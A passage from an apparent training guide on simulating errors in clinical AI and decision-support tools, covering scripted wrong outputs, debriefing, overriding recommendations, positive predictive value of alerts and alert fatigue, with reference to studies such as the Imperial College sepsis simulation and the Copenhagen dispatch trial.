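The second experiment, with 88 students, varied what happened before the critical error. Half the students saw one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier error. Students saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical error, and the number made no significant difference. Among those who had seen no earlier error, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and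 3 of 22 did after 20.

This is convenient for trainers, because five correct cases and a wrong sixth will fit into an afternoon. But they can test each trainee's response to a first error only once, because anyone who meets a second error is already on guard. Students who had met an early error went on to check 97.4% of the readings they needed in the longer sessions, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up while their stated trust in the aid recovered.

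Hospitals shouldn't expect these percentages. The same laboratory, using the same simulated capsule, found that 43% of students followed a first wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 20% in the other. The students had also used the aid for only hours, whereas a triage nurse may have used hers for a year and may be working with a full waiting room.

Trainers need to script both wrong advice and missing advice, because a trainee who copes well when the advice disappears may still follow a wrong recommendation. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a faultless aid in another process-control simulation. The aid then gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which slowed people down and made them slightly less accurate.

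The timing of an error can also affect whether trainees detect it. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reports a flight simulation in which some people did three tasks at once for half an hour. More of them detected a failure of the automation when it occurred in the first ten minutes than when it occurred in the last ten. People who only monitored the automation detected it equally well in both periods. Trainers comparing two paramedics should put the error at the same point in the session for both.

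One late error is therefore better for an assessment, and several errors are better for practice. A service could also follow the breast screening study's method and put a wrong output into a routine resuscitation exercise every few months, among many exercises in which the software is right. This would produce few results per trainee, but trainees would be less likely to expect the error.

### Piloting the case

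Before the course, the trainers should try the case on a few clinicians who won't be taking it. Some should work without the software. If they can't reach the panel's answer, the case is too hard to reveal anything about reliance. Others should see the wrong output, and if they all reject it immediately, the error is too obvious. The pilot may also show that triage nurses measure blood pressure on arrival out of habit, before they open the software. In that case the stale reading tests nothing, and the trainers need another error.

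Software can do part of this work. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) uses artificial psychologists that accept, change or defer a tool's mental health diagnoses through the same screen clinicians would use. A run like this before training can reveal a button that doesn't respond, but not how a tired nurse will react, because the artificial users follow rules the researchers gave them.

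### Concealment and the briefing

An exercise in spotting a wrong output fails if the trainees know in advance which output is wrong, but the trainers can tell them that the tool makes mistakes. Manzey and colleagues told their students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the first experiment, 18 of 42 students still followed the wrong diagnosis. The Macquarie students also heard that the software had occasionally been wrong and that they should always double-check it.

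A more specific warning can make an error easier to detect. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), participants did a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation missed one conflict between aircraft. They were better at detecting the miss if the instructions had led them to expect low reliability at that time. If a trainer says that the triage tool is unreliable with old readings and then presents one, the exercise mostly tests whether the nurse paid attention to the warning.

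However, the trainers shouldn't withhold what staff would know at work. If the supplier's instructions exclude pregnant patients, trainees need those instructions, because using them is one of the skills being tested. They may need examples too. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment on finding sea mines in sonar images. The researchers told participants that the detection system was imperfect and showed them a mine it had found, a mine it had missed, a correct all-clear and a false alarm.

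Concealing planned errors from trainees can be defended ethically because no real patient is at risk and software errors come without warning on a real shift. But a clinician who feels tricked in front of colleagues may stop trusting the trainers, or return to work distrusting a tool that works well. Concealment seems fair if trainees agree beforehand to meet errors without notice, know who will see their results, and learn about every planned error before they go home. If the training is part of a research study, an ethics committee should review the plan. Lyell and colleagues had ethics approval and debriefed their students afterwards.

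Withholding information about one output is different from telling trainees something false. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, although half did one block and the rest did four, so that nobody could guess when the experiment was about to end. Trainers could get much the same effect honestly by saying that the number of cases varies. They should never invent a clinical trial for the scripted tool, or claim that it is 95% accurate when a third of its outputs are wrong. A trainee might believe the figure and apply it to the real tool.

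Using a confederate to play a senior doctor who endorses the wrong advice requires more care. Trainees have good reasons to defer to a senior colleague, and some will feel that the trainers exploited this. The confederate should step out of the role as soon as the case ends and explain that the script required the endorsement.

A briefing for the triage case could be as short as this: "The software in these cases works like the urgency tool in your department. We have written its outputs, and some may be wrong. Use it as you would at work. We'll go through every output with you afterwards, and your manager won't see your results."

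### Running the case

The operator follows the script and releases the output at a set moment, such as when the nurse has entered the patient's symptoms. The script should cover what happens if the nurse refreshes the screen, phones the physician or asks a colleague. If refreshing the real system would bring in the new blood pressure, refreshing the simulated one has to do the same.

In the X-ray study, the students gave a provisional diagnosis before they saw the image or the software's findings. Asking for this diagnosis gives trainers a record of what the trainee thought beforehand. It also forces her to form a view, so trainers who want to know whether she does that unprompted should leave the question out.

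Manzey and colleagues stopped their second experiment as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. They then asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower. A trainer can do the same by pausing the case and asking the nurse for the patient's last blood pressure.

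### Debriefing wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

The trainer should hear the trainee's account before revealing which outputs were wrong. Once the nurse knows that the blood pressure was 45 minutes old, she may sincerely remember doubting it, even if she didn't at the time.

If she accepted the wrong urgency level, "Why didn't you check?" is a poor opening, because it sounds like an accusation and she may well have checked. Better questions ask what happened:

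- What did you think was wrong with the patient before you read the screen?
- Which readings did you look at, and what were they?
- Did anything about her not fit the suggested level, and what did you make of it?
- What would have made you doubt the software?

The nurse's answers in the debriefing help show what she needs to work on. If she never looked at the blood pressure, she needs a habit of checking it. If she looked but didn't take in the number, she needs to say readings aloud. If she saw that the pressure was low but trusted the software instead, she needs to talk about when her own findings should outweigh its output.

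The debriefing should spend as much time on wrong rejection of the software's advice as on wrong acceptance. Suppose the next patient is a man who looks comfortable, the software correctly suggests a high urgency level, and the nurse lowers it. The trainer can ask what information she had that the software lacked, how she checked whether her doubt was justified, and what could have happened to the man in the waiting room. It also helps to ask whether she would have rejected the same advice from an experienced colleague.

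To check the exercise itself, trainers can also ask, "Were you expecting the software to be wrong?" If most of the group say yes, the trainers have added too many errors, and the trainees' rejections of the software's output may reflect the session more than their normal practice.

The trainer then goes through each output in the script and says how often the department's real tool is wrong, if anyone has measured it. Otherwise, a nurse who has just seen two errors in six cases might go back to work and dismiss a correct alert.

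## Overriding a wrong recommendation

Suppose an emergency physician is treating a 70-year-old man with sepsis and a weak heart. His blood pressure is low, and the ambulance crew has already given him a litre of fluid. The decision support tool recommends two more litres within the hour, which could cause fluid to build up in his lungs. To prevent this error from harming the patient, the physician has to complete five steps, each of which is one of the eight observable skills.

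### Five steps, and how each can fail

The clinician first needs her own plan, such as giving a little more fluid and early noradrenaline, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Without one, she has only the tool's recommendation of two litres to consider, and that is a plausible amount for a patient with sepsis.

Next she compares her plan with the tool's. If her plan is only "some fluid", two litres will seem to fit. She may also notice that the tool agrees with her about giving fluid and overlook the amount.

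The clinician then checks which plan suits the patient. She can listen to his lungs, ask about his heart and look up how much fluid he has had. The tool's data may not include the litre of fluid the crew gave him, so rereading the screen might not reveal the error.

A clinician who notices that the AI's recommendation is wrong can still make a bad decision. She may distrust a recommendation of two litres of fluid and settle on one and a half, which is still too much for the patient. She may also put off the decision while the recommended fluid runs.

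Finally, she tells the nurse, who can see the same screen and may already be hanging the second bag.

### The Imperial College study

An experiment at Imperial College London recorded most of these steps separately. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care physicians into a simulated ward, one at a time. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The room had a manikin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen for the AI. A researcher played the bedside nurse.

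The physician examined the patient and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. She rated her confidence and said whether she wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if she was senior herself. The screen then showed the AI's doses, and she answered the same questions again. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Her answer showed whether she considered the doses dangerous or just wouldn't have chosen them herself.

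The AI tool was scripted to give each physician four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the tool. The researchers told them that the tool had done well on past patient data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively on new patients.

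Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where physicians didn't stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. No senior colleague took part, so counting these requests means assuming that one would have rejected the dose. The abstract compares the 92% with the 29%, which excludes requests for a senior opinion, even though physicians made them after 36% of safe recommendations.

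Physicians let about 13 unsafe doses through, and in about six of those cases they didn't ask for help. They also stopped about 44 safe doses, probably in some cases, but not necessarily all, because they relied too little on the AI. Nobody knows the ideal doses for a patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so a physician who thought a safe dose was too high may have had a reasonable case.

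Physicians who stopped a dose recommended by the AI may still have been influenced by it. Physicians changed their own prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's. Their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from what physicians would normally give, so even a weak influence could produce a large change. When Festor and colleagues measured each shift as a share of the gap between the physician's first dose and the AI's, they found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Trainers should therefore check a trainee's final dose as well as whether she rejected the tool's.

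### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen about 960 times in the unsafe cases and 700 times in the safe ones. This suggests they noticed something odd about the unsafe doses.

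The physicians didn't look more at the chart, the monitor or the manikin after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Of the five steps, they carried out the comparison but showed no sign of a renewed check. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a lack of interest in why the advice was wrong. A more charitable explanation is that the physicians had examined the patient only minutes earlier and may have needed nothing more to reject an extreme dose.

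A less obvious error would show whether clinicians go back to the patient when they need to. For the man with the weak heart, trainers could record the litre of fluid the crew had already given on the ambulance sheet but leave it out of the tool's data. The tool's recommendation of two more litres would then look reasonable to anyone who hadn't noticed the first.

### Asking a senior, and being talked round

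Physicians with less than five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. Juniors stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%. If requests for help are also counted, the figures rise to 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. The difference between the groups was not significant in either count.

Requests for help rose from 40% before physicians saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. The physicians whose doses moved most towards the unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help. Escalation could therefore catch some of the physicians influenced by a wrong recommendation, provided that someone answers their request. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior physicians only if they can reach a senior colleague.

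Asking was unusually easy in this study because a researcher raised the question every time and the physician only had to say yes. A paramedic has to think of it herself, find the number and admit her doubts to a physician she may never have met. In training, she should make the call, with a trainer playing the physician on duty.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision about whether to stop the dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted an unsafe dose they had first stopped. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the tool's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this.

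Two in 38 is too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere. The nurse was also a stranger with no authority over the physician's prescription. A consultant, or a paramedic's partner of ten years, might be much more persuasive. Trainers can test this with a confederate, who should sometimes argue against correct advice too, so that trainees don't learn to treat every objection as a sign that the tool is wrong.

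### What the study can say about emergency care

The Imperial physicians were under no time pressure. The unsafe recommendations they saw were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. When the researchers piloted the cases on other doctors, the doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Errors that cause trouble in practice are more likely to be ones that doctors disagree about.

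The task was also unfamiliar. Intensive care physicians usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose. In the simulation they chose the hourly dose themselves and made only one decision per patient, so they couldn't start with a small dose and adjust it based on the patient's response. The physicians came mostly from one London hospital trust and had agreed to take part in an AI study.

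This study isn't enough evidence to expect that emergency department staff would stop 83% of wrong recommendations. It also didn't train anyone, so it can't show that simulation makes clinicians better at overriding them. It provides a tested way to set up the exercise, in which clinicians prescribe before and after seeing the advice and answer a separate question about danger.

### Adapting advice instead of rejecting it

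Clinicians can also accept part of a recommendation and change the rest. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues studied this with written cases and a real AI model in their 2026 preprint, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's advice had looked better overall than the treatment the original clinicians chose, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complicated cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complicated cases each. A panel of five experts had already rated every treatment the physicians could choose.

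Without advice, physicians chose one of the top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time. Had they always followed the recommendation, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the tool helped, but it does show that physicians can do much better than the advice they receive.

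Physicians overrode poor recommendations partly by choosing a treatment next to the recommended one. The options formed a grid, with fluid choices along one side and blood pressure drug choices along the other, so a physician might keep the tool's fluid plan and change the drug plan. When the advice was poor, 38.8% of decisions were one square away from it, compared with 21.3% when it was good. With poor advice, these neighbouring choices were far more likely to be top-rated than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*.

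Physicians who received a recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, while physicians without advice chose it in 8.0%. The increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

Two other groups saw less direct advice, either a short list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. The researchers had expected the lists to leave more room for independent thought. Physicians shown the options to avoid chose a top-rated treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those shown a single recommendation. Few physicians wrote that the AI had made them reconsider a case, and most of those who did had seen the single recommendation. One said it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

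If a training exercise offers only "accept" and "reject", trainers can't see which parts of the advice trainees kept. Trainees should instead enter the treatment they would give.

### Changing one's mind when the tool is right

Clinicians who make their own decisions must also be willing to find out that they were wrong. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a clinic patient. The patient had felt tired and short of breath after a morning walk, had recovered within minutes and thought it was probably nothing. An ECG showed subtle changes. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

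Only 12% of the physicians chose that at first. Most preferred a stress test (which examines the heart during exertion) within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. They then read advice from GPT-4, a language model, and could revise their answers. Average scores on the case's four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman.

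These physicians changed their answers even after committing to them. But the trial didn't test deliberately wrong advice, and physicians who defer to good advice might also defer to bad advice. The model also had an advantage because it received a text description of the case that stated the ECG changes, while the physicians had to spot them themselves.

Goh and colleagues later gave the same case to versions of the model available in May 2024. Some answers recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. A physician who had learned from the trial that the model was good at chest pain could have followed that recommendation and made the same mistake that most participants had made unaided.

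### Whether explanations expose errors

Many tools give reasons for their recommendations, and in theory a clinician can spot a bad recommendation by finding a flaw in the reasons. The Imperial study put this to a partial test. Beside each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, in the AI's estimate
- how the change in dose would affect the patient's risk of dying
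- which five patient measurements had mattered most
- which three past cases had most influenced the advice.

The physicians looked at an explanation about 94 times in the unsafe cases and 75 times in the safe ones. The difference wasn't significant, but Nagendran and colleagues warn that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference reliably. They rated the explanations as useful, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the explanations they rated highly were not the ones they had looked at most.

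The study's bigger weakness as a test of explanations is that, for each patient, physicians saw the same explanations whether the dose was safe or unsafe. The explanations therefore contained nothing specific to the error, and the experiment can't show whether better ones would have helped.

Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-clinicians followed AI advice more when it came with an explanation, and the explanation's quality seemed to make no difference. They also cite a study of a tool for choosing antidepressants, in which explanations didn't stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. However, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that an explanation can encourage people to look again at a chest X-ray if they can check the explanation against the image.

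If an AI explains that "sepsis risk is high because the breathing rate is 28", a nurse can check this by counting the patient's breaths. She can't check "sepsis risk is high because of several vital signs", since it doesn't name the signs. Trainees can practise turning each explanation into something they can look up, measure or ask. If they can't, they shouldn't trust the recommendation more just because it came with an explanation.

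### Deciding before looking at the tool

A common suggestion is that clinicians make their own decision before looking at the tool. This would ensure that they complete the first of the five steps, and it would make the second easier. The Imperial physicians all worked this way, so their results can't show whether it helped. The Macquarie students also gave a provisional diagnosis before they saw the software's findings, and wrong findings still reduced their accuracy.

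*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians should consult an AI before or after forming their own answers. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other wrote down its answers, consulted the AI and then kept or revised them. The figures here are from the 2025 preprint; a journal published the trial in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

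The AI-first group scored 85% overall and the group that decided first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that would affect a patient most. The physicians who decided first did gain from the AI, as their scores on that part rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Similarly, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

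This result may not apply to a tool that makes serious mistakes. The AI alone scored close to 90%, while physicians without it scored 75%. With an AI that good, any arrangement that leads physicians to follow it more will raise their scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that AI output is more persuasive when physicians see it before finishing their own assessment, and cite an earlier radiology study that found this effect. If they are right, deciding first makes clinicians less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is correct or wrong.

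A study of emergency doctors in Türkiye shows how much correct advice might go unused. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors to check 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung before and after seeing software's annotations, which were always correct. When the signs were subtle, doctors judged the lung normal 339 times. After seeing the software mark the problem, they ordered a CT scan 211 of those times and did not order one the other 128 times.

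Some of those doctors may have believed the software and seen no need for a scan. Nobody in the study saw the software's output before giving their own answer, so the study can't show that committing to an answer made doctors stubborn. About 30% of the responses were also logically inconsistent. For example, a doctor saw a collapsed lung and then said the software had made her drop a scan she hadn't asked for.

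Deciding before using the AI added little time in the American trial. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when they could use the AI at once, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. The physicians had to write out three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, whereas a paramedic can tell her partner "I think it's his heart, and he should go in" in a few seconds.

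A language model's answer may also be influenced by the clinician's. The physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, its list matched a comparable physician's in only 3%. A clinician who wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore decide first but not share her answer until the model has replied.

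The rule makes most sense when wrong advice could do serious harm and a few seconds' delay won't, as with a drug dose or a decision to leave a patient at home. The evidence doesn't support it for every use of AI. Trainees should also learn to say what would change their minds, so that they don't just defend their first decision. Consistent with this, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who weighed AI output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off between person and machine.

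### One ambulance case in two versions

The patient in the invented case below resembles the one in the chest pain trial, but he is at home in his kitchen instead of in a clinic. The case includes stronger clues because so few physicians in the trial chose the emergency department at first.

A 68-year-old man became breathless and unusually tired on his morning walk, for the second time this week. His wife called an ambulance, but he feels fine now and wants to stay at home. He takes tablets for blood pressure and cholesterol, and his father had a heart attack in his early sixties. His pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level are normal, but his ECG shows clear changes that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The expert panel has agreed that the crew should give him aspirin, unless he has a reason not to take it, and drive him to the emergency department for blood tests.

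The crew has a scripted tool that takes the patient's history from an automatic transcript and recommends where he should go. Small type below the recommendation lists the symptoms the tool used. In the correct version, the list reads "breathlessness on exertion, two episodes", and the tool recommends the emergency department. In the incorrect version, the transcript has missed what his wife said from the hallway, so the list reads "tiredness after exercise, one episode", and the tool recommends leaving him at home with a stress test in three days.

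| Step | Tool right: go to the emergency department | Tool wrong: stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | Before opening the tool, the paramedic tells her partner what she suspects and where the man should go | The same |
| Comparison | She says whether the tool agrees with her plan | She says that the tool would leave him at home and she wouldn't |
| Check | She compares the listed symptoms with what the couple told her, and looks at the ECG again if she had planned to leave him at home | She sees that the breathlessness and the first episode are missing, and confirms both with the wife |
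| Decision | She accepts the recommendation, even if it means changing her plan | She overrides it and takes him in, or phones the duty physician if she still has doubts |
| Communication | She explains to the man why he should go although he feels well | She tells her partner and the man why she disagrees with the tool, records the reason and repeats it at the hospital |

A wrong recommendation to leave the man at home is hardest to catch for a paramedic who had already planned to do so, because it matches her plan and gives her no reason to reconsider. She can avoid a commission error only by noticing the listed symptoms or looking at the ECG again. The trainer therefore needs to hear her plan before the recommendation appears.

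The version with the correct recommendation tests crews who expect a trick. A paramedic who leaves the man at home because she assumes the tool must be wrong has failed as badly as one who follows the incorrect recommendation in the other version.

Each crew should see only one version, because they would recognise the man the second time. Trainers can write a second patient of similar difficulty and give each crew the correct tool for one patient and the incorrect tool for the other. Trainers can also test the last step by having a confederate play the partner, who glances at the screen, reads "stay at home" and starts packing up the equipment. The paramedic then has to tell him that they are taking the man to hospital.

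## Recognising false alarms and missed alarms

A dispatcher whose screen suddenly signals a cardiac arrest may not yet have a plan of her own to compare with the alert, unlike the paramedic in the kitchen. To respond sensibly, she needs a rough idea of how often these alerts are true, because most of them can be false even when the tool is accurate.

### Why most alerts from an accurate tool can be false

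Three measures describe how well an alert performs:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool raises an alert.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises none.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are true.

A dispatcher looking at an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which depends on both the tool and how common the condition is. Suppose a dispatch centre takes 10,000 calls, of which 1% are for cardiac arrests, and its tool has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%.

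| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 85 | 297 | 382 |
| No alert | 15 | 9,603 | 9,618 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 85 of the 382 alerts are true, or about 22%. The tool raises a false alarm on just 3% of the calls without an arrest, but there are 99 times as many of those calls as there are arrests. As a formula, with prevalence meaning the share of calls that are arrests:

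Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 1% of emergency calls involve cardiac arrest, and a tool detects arrests with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity, 22% of its alerts will be correct (0.0085 ÷ (0.0085 + 0.0297)). Detecting every arrest would raise this only to 25%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to 46%. If 10% of calls were arrests, 76% of the original tool's alerts would be correct.

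### Responding to an alert that is probably false

An alert raises the chance of a cardiac arrest from 1% to 22%, making it 22 times as likely. A trainee who learns the 22% figure might still decide to wait for more evidence before acting, but the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Ignoring a true alert may lead to the patient's death, while acting on a false alarm may send an ambulance on an unnecessary emergency run and lead a caller to press briefly on the chest of someone with a pulse.

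The dispatcher should therefore start the response and check the alert at the same time. Suppose one question about breathing rules out nine in ten false alarms and never rules out a real arrest. About 30 false alarms would remain alongside the 85 true ones, so about three in four of the remaining alerts would be true.

A patient in cardiac arrest may still gasp (agonal breathing), and a caller may report this as breathing. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, by Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), examines the words callers use for breathing in calls dispatched as arrests. A husband who hears his wife gasp may answer yes to "Is she breathing?", so trainees need to practise asking callers what they can see.

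### The Copenhagen trial

The figures in the example are close to those from a real dispatch centre. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of Copenhagen's call software, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second and raised an alert when the probability passed a threshold. Dispatchers saw a random half of the alerts, and the system suppressed the rest. They could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, the protocol required them to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

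The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 0.7% were confirmed cardiac arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, and 17.8% of its alerts were correct. When dispatchers judged a call to be an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, so they were already used to sending help to many patients who turned out not to be in arrest.

The alerts barely changed what dispatchers did. Dispatchers recognised about the same share of arrests with and without alerts, and took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. They recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared in the group without alerts. In 22 of 318 arrests, dispatchers saw an alert and still didn't recognise the arrest.

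Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had heeded every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A centre with ambulances to spare might accept this more readily than one with patients already waiting.

The researchers concluded that they should have given dispatchers more education about the software. Training might have helped with the 22 missed arrests, but it couldn't have improved recognition much, since dispatchers already recognised about nine in ten arrests without an alert.

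Evidence has grown slowly since then, while use of AI has grown faster. The 2026 systematic review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* includes three studies on recognising arrests or speeding up the emergency response. Carey's *Survey* (2026), which covered 740 emergency communications staff, reports that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, though respondents thought it should start with routine work such as transcription and translation. Seattle's fire department ran its AI call analysis for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

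### How false alarms lead staff to ignore true ones

*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention to alerts that follows many false or unhelpful ones. In Copenhagen, about five alerts a day appeared across the whole centre, and about one was for a real cardiac arrest. An individual dispatcher might work several shifts without seeing a true alert.

Long runs of false alarms are normal at these rates. If 22% of alerts are true and alerts are independent of each other, there is a 28% chance that the next five will all be false and an 8% chance that the next ten will be. A dispatcher who dismisses every alert will be right 78% of the time, and each correct dismissal saves her some effort. Even the true alerts may seem useless to her, because they often concern patients she already suspects are in arrest. True alerts help her most when she doesn't suspect an arrest, but those alerts look the same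 as false ones.

The review *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* reports that even accurate tools brought no benefit at the bedside when they disrupted nurses' work or added to alert fatigue. Training can't make a poor alert more accurate, but it can teach staff a check that is quick enough to keep using when alerts are frequent.

### A sepsis alert in current use

The best-studied hospital example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Outside researchers tested how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which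 hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% of flagged patients at the University of Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Trainers therefore need figures from their own hospital, because a nurse who has learned to expect one true alert in four would be misled at Michigan, where about one in eight is true.

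A lower threshold catches more patients but produces more false alarms. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals without showing clinicians its scores. At one threshold it caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, but only 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Hospitals can also suppress repeat alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert and found substantially fewer alerts, but the remaining ones were no more accurate.

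In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. When Wong and colleagues set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis. Trainers should find out which version their staff use.

Even a correct sepsis alert doesn't show whether the patient can safely be given intravenous fluids. Scientific American describes an emergency nurse, Hart, whose charge nurse told him to start fluids after an AI system flagged a patient for sepsis. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused.

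### Why silence is harder to question

In the dispatch example, 15 of the 9,618 calls without an alert are cardiac arrests, or about one in 640. A dispatcher who assumes that no alert means no cardiac arrest will therefore almost always be right. An alert gives her something specific to check at a particular moment, but without one she has to decide for herself when to look again.

The absence of an alert can also mean that the tool hasn't assessed the patient. During the Copenhagen trial, the servers lacked capacity, so the software didn't process a quarter of all calls. Dispatchers could not tell whether it was running on a particular call or whether the trial was suppressing an alert.

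Epic's second sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues discarded those scores on the company's advice. Depending on the site, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases began in that hour without a blood count. If a triage nurse sees no sepsis alert for a patient who has just arrived, the model may not yet be able to score that patient reliably.

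Missed alarms are also harder to study than false ones. The Copenhagen trial enrolled only calls in which the software had detected a possible arrest, so it could not show how dispatchers handled the roughly 165 arrests the software missed. In the Epic study, patients counted as having sepsis only if they eventually received antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If the model and the staff both missed a patient's sepsis completely, that patient would not be counted as a missed case.

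### False reassurance in the Ohio State study

Engineers at Ohio State University studied a related problem, in which the tool gives a misleading prediction. In a simulated remote monitoring task, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't.

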